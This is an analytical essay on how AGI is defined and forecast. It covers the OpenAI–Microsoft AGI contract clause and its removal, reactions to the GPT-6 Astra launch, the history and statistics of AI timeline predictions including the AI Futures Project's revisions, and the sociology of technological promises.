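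Even people who say they only want a common vocabulary end up making such choices. Morris and colleagues started with that aim, but they rejected Suleyman's money-making test partly because it might encourage dangerous behaviour, which is a judgement about what AI should be for. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models of 2023 were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, but said the models already had the most important parts of AGI, without explaining why those weaknesses mattered less. Weak arithmetic was a fair objection in 2023, but it no longer is, because models now prove new theorems.

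Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that no experiment can determine which abilities people should care about. But once someone has chosen the tasks, the level of skill and the people to compare against, whether a machine passes is a factual question. Most definitions leave some of these choices open. As Scientific American notes, Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to use, how many a system must perform to count as general, or how to measure the human standard.

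### The clause in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI and Microsoft could not leave the definition of AGI open, because their contract depended on it. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

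The public did not see the contract's definition until 2026, when the document became an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The lawyers took this definition from the charter, a mission statement, and changed only "systems" to the singular. This change might have mattered, because a thousand specialised systems could together outperform people at most work even if no single system did.

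The word "most" could have caused worse confusion. One machine might do 60 per cent of the tasks in every job but no job completely, while another might do 60 per cent of jobs completely and be useless at the rest. Both could be said to do most work, but they would affect employment very differently.

Journalists had trouble repeating the definition accurately. Fortune (2025) described it as performing most "economically-valuable cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. That version is much easier to meet because it leaves out physical work and requires the machine only to equal people. The Daily Star column *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* has the machine outperforming "most humans" and then asks what "most people" means, a question the actual wording does not raise. More usefully, it also asks whether anyone could measure such performance before companies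 had put the machine to work.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that under a 2023 agreement OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to. Willison takes this to mean that profit had become the definition of AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an extra condition, on top of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so AGI looked years away under either reading.

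The $100 billion threshold was less precise than it looks, because the report describes systems with "the ability to generate" the profits. Somebody would have had to forecast OpenAI's earnings to say whether AGI existed. Profit is also a bad proxy for intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from software that doesn't meet any definition in the table, while a system smarter than any person might earn little if competitors sold equally good systems.

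Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones in a podcast that February. Landymore's *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, which takes its title from his description of them, covers Microsoft's doubts that OpenAI could achieve AGI at all. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI in 2024, and Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports his allegation that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put the model outside Microsoft's licence. Musk wanted AGI to have arrived and Microsoft had good reason to want it far off, and the definition was loose enough for both to argue their case.

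On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The new terms also made the decision matter less, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even to models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The companies would also stop sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI.

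Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to have a panel decide whether AGI had been reached, but they did not say who would sit on it or what criteria it would use. The Decoder reports in *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* that Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI or a timeline for it.

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft were still saying that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed. On 27 April they dropped the arrangement. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Brockman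 confirmed in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

OpenAI and Microsoft worked together for almost seven years without agreeing on what AGI was, and they never published a better definition. As the decision about whether AGI had been reached came closer, they first arranged for a third party to judge it, then made less depend on the answer, and finally replaced the question with fixed dates.

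### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended. Brockman told reporters at a briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and he closed by welcoming them to it. He thought people looking back in a couple of years would say AGI was created around that time, and that "it might be about this model".

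*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the fullest account of the briefing, by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack. Brockman acknowledged that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". As he described it, AGI is an excellent example of what McGee calls an ideograph.

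Some of these statements commit him to much more than others. Nobody can refute a claim that a feeling is "not unreasonable". The claim about hindsight could turn out wrong, but only once future observers agree on what they are looking back at. "Welcome to the AGI era" asserts that the era has arrived.

Reporters gave different accounts of Brockman's position. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that he said outright that Astra qualified.

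GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI created, measures how well models do economically valuable work, which bears on the company's own definition of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that the launch materials left it out. Brockman therefore announced an AGI era without giving the result most relevant to the charter, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly. He pointed instead to Astra's skill at operating a computer, such as filling in forms and working through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed".

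People responded according to the definitions they already held. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells OpenAI its chips, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Walsh offered to eat his hat if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. That is a fair challenge to anyone who says Astra matches all human mental abilities, but it has little to do with the charter's definition, because employers rarely pay for those things. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, questioned another phrase OpenAI has used for AGI, "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, and smarter at what. She thought nobody could say that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by.

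In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser went back to people who had used the term before it was fashionable. Agüera y Arcas still thought that AGI had arrived with the first language models, which were general even though they were, as Musser puts it, "barely articulate". Joscha Bach, another early advocate, thought it had not arrived, because a truly intelligent machine would learn much more from far less reading. Goertzel had been using Astra and said that it only did faster what he could already do himself. This is a weak objection, since a machine does not have to surpass Goertzel to be as general as a person. His complaint that it lacks a creative spark is stronger, though he would need to say how anyone could check for one.

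Most of these people could have agreed on Astra's abilities and limits and still given opposite answers.

### Who gains from the vagueness

Critics think this suits the companies. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is itself a marketing term for different technologies, and that their sellers profit when customers think the technologies resemble human minds. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who doubts that general intelligence exists even in people, has called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Altman himself called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in 2026.

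OpenAI's conduct supports the critics. In August 2025 Altman said AGI was "not a super useful term". In October the company signed a contract in which large sums depended on AGI, and the following September its president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, now want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to "define what that means" at that point. Setting a date is an improvement, but they will write the criteria after seeing the result.

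Still, vagueness did not always help OpenAI. Under the Microsoft contract, it gave a major investor reason to distrust the company, and it gave Musk an argument to use in court. For years, OpenAI also had sole power to declare AGI and stood to gain from doing so, but it never did. The profit threshold may explain part of that restraint, but a company that applied the label whenever convenient would have tried. The launch of Astra fits the critics' account better, because by then the claim had no downside. Bender and Hanna's low opinion of the technology itself is a separate matter, and it looks less justified now than when they expressed it.

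Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object when companies present the choice of definition as a technical one and then make it for everybody. They accept that definitions vary, since they expect people with different values to disagree. A precise definition written by OpenAI would satisfy a critic who wanted clarity, but not them. In a later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin and a larger group of co-authors warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which a shared term hides differences in what people want.

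Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, suggested a more innocent explanation in June 2026. He compared AGI to a destination that is clear from afar and becomes blurred only on arrival. Two people driving towards a city can see it on the horizon and know which way to go, even though they may disagree once they reach the suburbs about whether they are in the city yet.

The history of the definitions fits this well. In 2005 no machine came close to meeting any definition in the table. The choice of definition began to affect whether a machine counted as AGI only around 2023, when language models could do some of what each definition required. If AGI were an empty word, there would be no reason for the disagreement to become serious then. Irving's comparison also explains why people who could not define AGI were still right to expect machines to become much more general.

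But different definitions of AGI can put its arrival years apart. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put it in 2023, while by the charter's definition, with physical work included, it has not happened by late 2026. The gap is already more than three years, and robots may need many more. A gap of that size makes little difference to a forecast that AGI will come "this century", but it matters for a forecast of 2027 or for a contract. People can also agree that AGI is coming and discover only later that they meant different things by it. A machine that earns $100 billion and a machine that questions its owner's goals may be separate achievements.

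### Whether vagueness holds people together

McGee, Rip and Voß, and Star and Griesemer all describe people who cooperate without agreeing on meaning. Nobody has shown that the lack of agreement makes cooperation on AGI possible, and there are at least two other explanations for the cooperation.

A term may become vague because it is popular. When a few dozen researchers used "AGI" in the early 2000s, they had a fairly common purpose. Then investors, executives, regulators and novelists took up the word, and each group added a meaning. The term could therefore have both a large following and a loose definition even if the looseness attracted nobody. People may also have been drawn in because the machines got better. Investors who watched language models improve every few months had a reason to fund them, whatever anyone called the goal.

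Large numbers of people can also work together toward a precise goal. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth by the end of the decade, and hundreds of thousands of people worked on it. A vague goal might still help when the participants want different things.

An experiment could test directly whether vagueness creates support. Researchers could show investors, engineers or voters the same proposal, describing its goal to some as "AGI" and to each of the others with one randomly chosen definition. If vagueness has this effect, the undefined version should attract more people than the precise versions do on average, and a broader mix of them. Researchers could then tell the supporters of "AGI" what their fellow supporters meant by it. If their support had depended on not knowing that they disagreed, some should withdraw.

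It would also help to ask people in the field what they mean by AGI and what they think their colleagues mean. They have an illusion of consensus only if they wrongly think their colleagues share their definition. Altman and Nadella did not have this illusion, since they publicly discussed their lack of a shared definition and continued to do business.

A rougher, historical test is whether a coalition weakens when someone imposes a definition, even if funding and technical progress stay the same. It should if vagueness is what holds the coalition together. The OpenAI–Microsoft clause looks like such a case, because relations became strained as the definition began to matter, and the companies then removed the clause. But the case cannot settle the question, because over the same years OpenAI also came to need far more computing power, wanted to restructure as a business and began to compete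 with Microsoft. The companies might have quarrelled just as badly over who would own AGI even if they had defined it clearly.

The evidence so far supports only the claim that a loose definition lets people postpone a disagreement they would otherwise have to settle, as the parties to the Microsoft contract did repeatedly. We don't know whether they would have parted without a loose definition. Improvements in AI probably better explain why so many people came to share the expectation after 2022, but they can't explain why it survived the decades when AI improved slowly.

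## Why the predicted date kept moving into the future

People often complain that AI is always about twenty years away. If so, this would help explain why people kept expecting AI through decades of slow progress, because forecasters who keep moving the date never reach it. Armstrong and Sotala treated the complaint as a folk theorem and tested it on predictions made since 1950.

### Ninety-five predictions

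Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers at the Singularity Institute, found 257 predictions about AI in the literature, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Some people had predicted only a weaker machine or a much stronger one, and he left their dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common. He had to guess when the wording was loose, since "within thirty years" could mean a range with its midpoint fifteen years away or a deadline thirty years away.

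Predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and seven fell after 2100, but many predictions put AI a similar number of years ahead of when they were made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 per cent) they classed as non-expert. They called the expert figure weak evidence of a preference for that range, and repeated a cynical explanation for it, that someone who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something that will soon matter, but can't be proved wrong during their current career.

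Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had looked about as many years ahead as the others. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasters were probably repeating old errors. This doesn't follow, because a forecast of "twenty years" that was badly wrong in 1965 could be right in 2010, when it meant 2030. That was also the median date in the whole collection, and it looks far more reasonable in late 2026 than it did in 2012.

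Armstrong and Sotala distrusted expert predictions because people learn to judge well when they get repeated practice on similar cases and quick feedback, and AI forecasters get neither. They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which they called "grind", from progress that depends on insight. Managers can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but insight is harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. Many forecasters extrapolated the growth of computing power, which comes from grind, without showing that AI needed no new insight.

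### A misread column

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. It recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and 62 entries were labelled "expert authority". That label covered experts who offered only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. Experts who gave an argument were counted as non-experts.

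*Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, which makes the same correction on the blog of Grace's research group, AI Impacts, lists some of the error's effects. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Darrach, the *Life* reporter, was counted as an expert, and Goertzel was not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) had already used the same data in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* to call expert judgement of AI timelines poor.

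Grace could find the mistake because the data were public. Armstrong had released them in the post *AI timeline prediction data*, along with a copy that left out his own estimates so that readers could make theirs independently. He then redid the analysis for the correction, with people sorted by what they actually worked on.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
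|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the complaint about "twenty years" seems to fit AGI researchers and futurists much better than it fits everyone else.

According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts also cleaned the collection. It removed duplicates, survey results, entries that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, then added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. The median date stayed at 2030 under Armstrong's coding method. AI Impacts preferred to record the earliest year by which each person thought AI was more likely than not to exist, which gave a median of 2037.

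Among predictions made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside these fields and futurism. Each group was small. AGI researchers now seem likely to have come closest, although one would expect them to be the most biased.

The cleaned data support a loose version of the folk theorem. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the expected wait was only 0.13, so people who spoke decades later did not expect a noticeably shorter wait. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so a trend would be hard to detect. All six predictions made before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the chance of all six doing so would be only 1 in 64, so the early predictors probably were unusually optimistic.

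### The Maes-Garreau law

Some people think forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, once listed people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and found that the predicted dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this into a "law" that people predict exciting technologies for the last years of their lives, and named it after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Nobody kept Maes's data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

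Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts checked the law by comparing predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were about eighty, a thirty-year-old would predict a wait of fifty years and a seventy-year-old a wait of ten. In the cleaned data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically none.

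This counts against the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their lives. A weaker claim, that they usually predict it within their lifetimes, is nearly useless as a test of wishful thinking, because a forty-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years will confirm it, whatever the reason for the prediction. The law may still hold for mind copying, which would save the predictor's life more directly than human-level AI would.

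### Which predictions people record

The predicted date can also move into the future without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten researchers in 1960 each expect AI in a different year, 1970, 1980 and so on up to 2060. They never revise their predictions, and they speak publicly only if they expect AI within 25 years. In 1960 the public hears 1970 and 1980. In 1980 it hears 1990 and 2000, and in 2000 it hears 2010 and 2020. Each time, the announced dates are ten and twenty years away, but they come from different researchers.

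AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives reasons to think that predictions of early AI are more likely to be written and published. People who expect AI soon find it more alarming or exciting, so they write about it more, and publishers prefer what they write. Someone who writes a book about life in 2050 will mention AI if they expect it by then, but may not think to say so if they don't.

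Collectors add to the problem when they record only one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. It also contained several estimates of seventy years from a group who had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", much later and never. Whoever compiled those figures kept the first answer and dropped the others, so the seventy-year figure reflected the options offered more than the respondents' own estimates.

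Surveys should be less biased toward early dates than public statements are, since they also reach people who have nothing exciting to announce. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. About half the surveys gave later dates, in one case by 23 years, and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The group estimated this bias at less than a decade overall. Its *AI Timelines* suggests that a larger bias, on the scale of decades, arises because optimists are more likely to enter the field. That would affect surveys of researchers as much as public statements.

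### When a later date is reasonable

A forecaster who keeps saying "twenty years" may be doing nothing wrong. Suppose someone rolls a twenty-sided die once a year, and intelligent machines arrive when it first shows a 1. The hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet, is always 5 per cent, so the average wait is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 years. If thirty years pass without a 1, which happens about 21 per cent of the time, the average wait from then on is still 20 years, so a forecaster who knew the odds would have said "twenty years" in 1960 and again in 1990.

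Nobody knows the hazard rate for AI, so years without the event are evidence about it. If the rate were 10 per cent a year, the chance of thirty years passing without the event would be about 4 per cent. If it were 2 per cent a year, the chance would be about 55 per cent. After thirty such years, a reasonable person therefore gives more weight to low rates and expects a longer wait than before.

A gamma distribution, a standard way to spread belief over possible rates, shows how much longer. It has two settings. The "shape" works roughly like a number of events already seen, and the "rate", confusingly, like a number of years spent watching for them. Take a shape of 3 and a rate of 40 years. The average hazard is then 3/40, or 7.5 per cent a year. The expected wait is longer than 1 ÷ 0.075, or 13 years, because the low hazards that remain possible would bring very long waits, and these pull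 the average up. The formula is:

expected wait = years watched ÷ (shape − 1) = 40 ÷ 2 = 20 years

After thirty years without the event, the shape is still 3 because the number of events has not changed. The years watched rise from 40 to 70, so the expected wait becomes 70 ÷ 2, or 35 years. Each year without the event adds half a year to the expected wait, and the wait is counted from a year later, so the expected date moves a year and a half later. A forecaster who in 1960 expected AI in 1980 would by 1990 expect it in 2025, without having made any mistake in reasoning.

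Other evidence can shorten the expected wait again. Suppose a major partial success arrives at the end of those thirty years, and that such successes come at the same unknown rate as the final one. This adds one event, raising the shape to 4 and cutting the expected wait from 35 years to 70 ÷ 3, or about 23. A second such success would cut it to 17.5. People who watched language models learn to converse and write programs had evidence of this sort, though nobody can say exactly how many events it was worth.

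The die comparison excuses fewer forecasters than it seems to, because it applies only to those who thought AI could arrive in any year. Someone who expects AI in twenty years, and gives it almost no chance of arriving in the first ten, learns almost nothing when ten years pass without it, and should then predict "ten years". If they say "twenty" again, they need some other reason, such as a method that stopped working. Few of the early forecasters said how likely they thought an early arrival was, so we can't tell whether their later dates were justified.

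### A test for honest revision

A forecaster who knows that next year's predicted date will be two years later than this year's should add the two years now. Honest forecasters therefore can't expect their dates to move earlier or later on average. This holds for the die even though its expected date usually moves later. Each year there is a 95 per cent chance that the expected date moves one year later, and a 5 per cent chance that AI arrives 19 years before that date. The average change is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19, which is zero.

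Three tests help distinguish honest revision from evasion. Forecasters who follow real evidence should sometimes move their dates earlier and sometimes later. They should say beforehand what would change their minds, since almost anything can serve as a reason afterwards. An outsider should not be able to predict the size and direction of their next revision from the previous ones, unless the forecasters had openly given AI a matching chance of arriving early.

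A short run of changes in the same direction proves little, because four changes that are each equally likely to go either way will all go the same way one time in eight. A forecaster can also pass the test and still be badly wrong. The rule is exact only for average dates and for the chance of arrival by a fixed year, while most forecasters publish medians.

### The changing dates of the AI Futures Project

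Most forecasters revise too rarely for anyone to apply this test. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revises often and publishes its reasons. It became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027.

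The year 2027 was never the whole team's central estimate. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors later explained that 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year. The median, the year by which the chance reaches one half, was later because AI might take much longer but could not arrive much sooner.

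Several newspapers then compared the old mode with newer medians or model outputs, and so overstated the delay. The title *AI 2027* makes this mistake easier to make. Kokotajlo's date slipped by about three and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026 by that measure, but his median slipped by about two and a half. The AI Futures Project objected to the comparison in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, though it admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

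The same post lists the medians and uses "AGI" to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
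| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By January 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast later four times in a year, by more than three years in total. This looked like the old pattern of repeated delay, but his next change moved the date earlier. Over a longer period, neither forecaster kept predicting that AI was the same number of years away. Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from about fifty years in 2018 to under five at the end of 2022. He then kept his date at 2027 for two years, so the wait continued to shrink.

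The project gave reasons for moving its dates in both directions. Lifland moved his later in July 2025, partly because the team had found errors in its own model. In April 2026 he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates earlier because AI was improving faster on a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. They had thought this length doubled every five and a half months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate to four months, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought necessary for full automation of programming from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. This was a weaker reason, since he changed the standard after seeing the result. But the change moved his date closer, so it didn't give him more time before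 the prediction could be checked.

Commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader asked what could change the forecasts. The reply listed a clear acceleration in METR's measure, good studies of how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the last two to build new versions of their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They were forecasting the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median date moved from mid-2028 to November 2027, and Lifland's from mid-2030 to January 2030.

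Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because he had guessed the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also acknowledges in a footnote that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Less than three months later, they decided the model had been wrong.

A METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, changed their minds. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined test score, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was by then responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Eighty per cent of the extra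 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with the group's sharpest change so far. They all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029, and the others had been less confident. The group now also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

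The project's published forecasts showed how unlikely it had considered this result, and a forecaster should change their mind a lot after such a surprise. But the size of the change depends heavily on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, its contribution would be about 1.45 times instead of 1.7. METR's estimate of the total acceleration also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and at 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration for AI to have caused. METR thought that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence for this from the public version.

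The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but late. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he argued that many people were making updates they had failed to make earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half. He has a point about the project, which noted in April that researchers at AI companies expected automated research sooner than it did, but gave their view little weight. It was still sensible to wait for an outside organisation to check, because AI companies profit when people believe their researchers.

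If Mowshowitz is right, the project failed part of the test in an unusual way. Its changes in April, August and November 2026 all brought the dates closer, and an attentive outsider could have predicted the last one. Most other forecasters had also underestimated AI progress over the previous eighteen months, as Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Revising dates in a predictable direction is a fault in a forecaster, but here it was the opposite of evasion, because each change left less time before events could prove the project wrong.

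In August, the project adopted a clearer way to excuse a missed date. Its forecasts would from then on assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow down on purpose, as the authors are urging them to, a missed date will not count against the forecast. The authors announced this condition in advance and had a fair reason for it, since they wanted to separate what is possible from what politicians will allow. But after a partial slowdown, somebody would have to decide how much of the delay the slowdown had caused.

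## How failed projects leave the general promise standing

When a predicted date passes, a forecaster working alone can easily change it, but a laboratory that hired staff on the strength of the promise has more to lose, as does whoever paid for the staff. Their project may close, but the broader promise that justified it often survives. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) sought to explain how promises become so influential. He mainly argues that people convert them into requirements, so that after one person says something could happen, other people soon have to make it happen.

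### The promise-requirement cycle

The cycle starts when somebody makes a promise, usually in broad terms. Other people accept it, meaning they think it deserves a response even if they aren't sure of it. A ministry or a company then puts it on its agenda and sets requirements, such as how cheap a device should be or how long it should last. Researchers get money to meet them, along with a few years in which nobody expects a profit. Sociologists call this a protected space. When a milestone arrives, the funder compares the results with the requirements. If the results fall short, the funder can stop paying, or the two sides can restate the promise with a later date or an easier target and repeat the cycle. Borup and Konrad write that repeated rounds may narrow the gap between the promise and the work, but not always.

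A technology is harder to ignore once people see it as a requirement rather than a possibility. When a government has a programme for it, a university without a research group in the field has to explain why, and a company has to wonder what its competitors are doing. Ruef and Markard (2005), who studied fuel cell development, point out that people who are not convinced by a technology may still join in because others have.

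Van Lente and Arie Rip studied membrane technology in a 1998 paper. A membrane is a thin barrier that lets some substances through and holds others back. Hospitals used membranes to clean the blood of kidney patients, and engineers used them to take salt out of sea water, but the people doing this work did not see themselves as one profession. By the 1980s governments were looking for "strategic" technologies to support, and "membrane technology" looked promising.

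Membrane technology was a policy label before it was a research field. Officials accepted a broad promise, that membranes would separate substances more cleanly and cheaply than older methods, and put it on their agendas. Once they had a budget for membrane technology, they needed specialists in it. Chemists and engineers who had worked on separate problems began to describe their work as membrane technology. Officials asked them for research priorities, the priorities became projects with targets, and the researchers had to deliver what other people had promised under the label. Van Lente describes the result as a "social world" that emerged around a possible future technology.

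After that, a single failed project could not easily discredit the field. If a membrane clogged, engineers could blame that membrane and ask for money to build a better one. In this case they would have been right, since most of the world's desalination plants now use membranes.

Van Lente's thesis also covers a smaller and a larger case. At the Dutch chemical company Akzo, expectations shaped the agenda of a single research project and protected it. In the worldwide race to develop high-definition television, people acted on a much more general promise, the promise of technology itself.

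### Why failure seldom reaches the upper levels

People have expectations of particular projects, of whole fields and of technology in society. Simon and Newell's chess forecast was about a specific achievement, "machines will think" is a promise about the whole field of AI, and the belief that technology brings progress is broader still. The failure of the chess forecast in 1967 counted heavily against the forecast itself, a little against the promise that machines will think and hardly at all against the belief in progress.

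A general promise with no deadline survives failed projects partly because it only requires that some project succeed eventually, so each failure rules out only one candidate. Suppose each project has a 10 per cent chance of fulfilling the promise if it is true, and no chance if it is false. A failure is then 90 per cent likely if the promise is true and certain if it is false, so by Bayes' rule each failure multiplies the odds that the promise is true by 0.9. Someone who began at 50 per cent confidence should fall to about 47 per cent after one failure, 26 per cent after ten and 11 per cent after twenty.

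It is reasonable to keep believing in a general promise after one project fails, but twenty independent failures should weaken that belief. If all twenty projects used the same hopeless method, we learn little more from them about untried methods than we would from one. Partial successes also make the promise more likely again.

Few people keep such a count. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, writes that in principle nobody tests whether generic promises are valid. He suggests that people judge these promises more by whether the goal is legitimate, and specific promises more by whether they are credible. For example, a failed drug trial makes the drug company less credible but doesn't give people a reason to stop wanting cures.

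Joly quotes an extreme example from 2004, when an American commerce official said that nanotechnology offered the potential to feed the hungry, enable the blind to see and repair damage to the environment, and that trying to halt it would therefore be unethical. Because the claim was about potential, no experiment in nanotechnology could have refuted it, and anyone who argued against it would have seemed to argue against feeding the hungry.

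Promoters can make failure less awkward by treating it as a normal stage. The consultancy Gartner publishes a curve called the hype cycle, on which interest in a new technology peaks early, sinks into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers as the technology proves itself. Joly objects that the curve makes disappointment look natural, so nobody has to answer for the promises that led to it or learns much from them. People whose technology will never recover can also take comfort from the curve, because during the trough they can't tell whether a recovery is coming.

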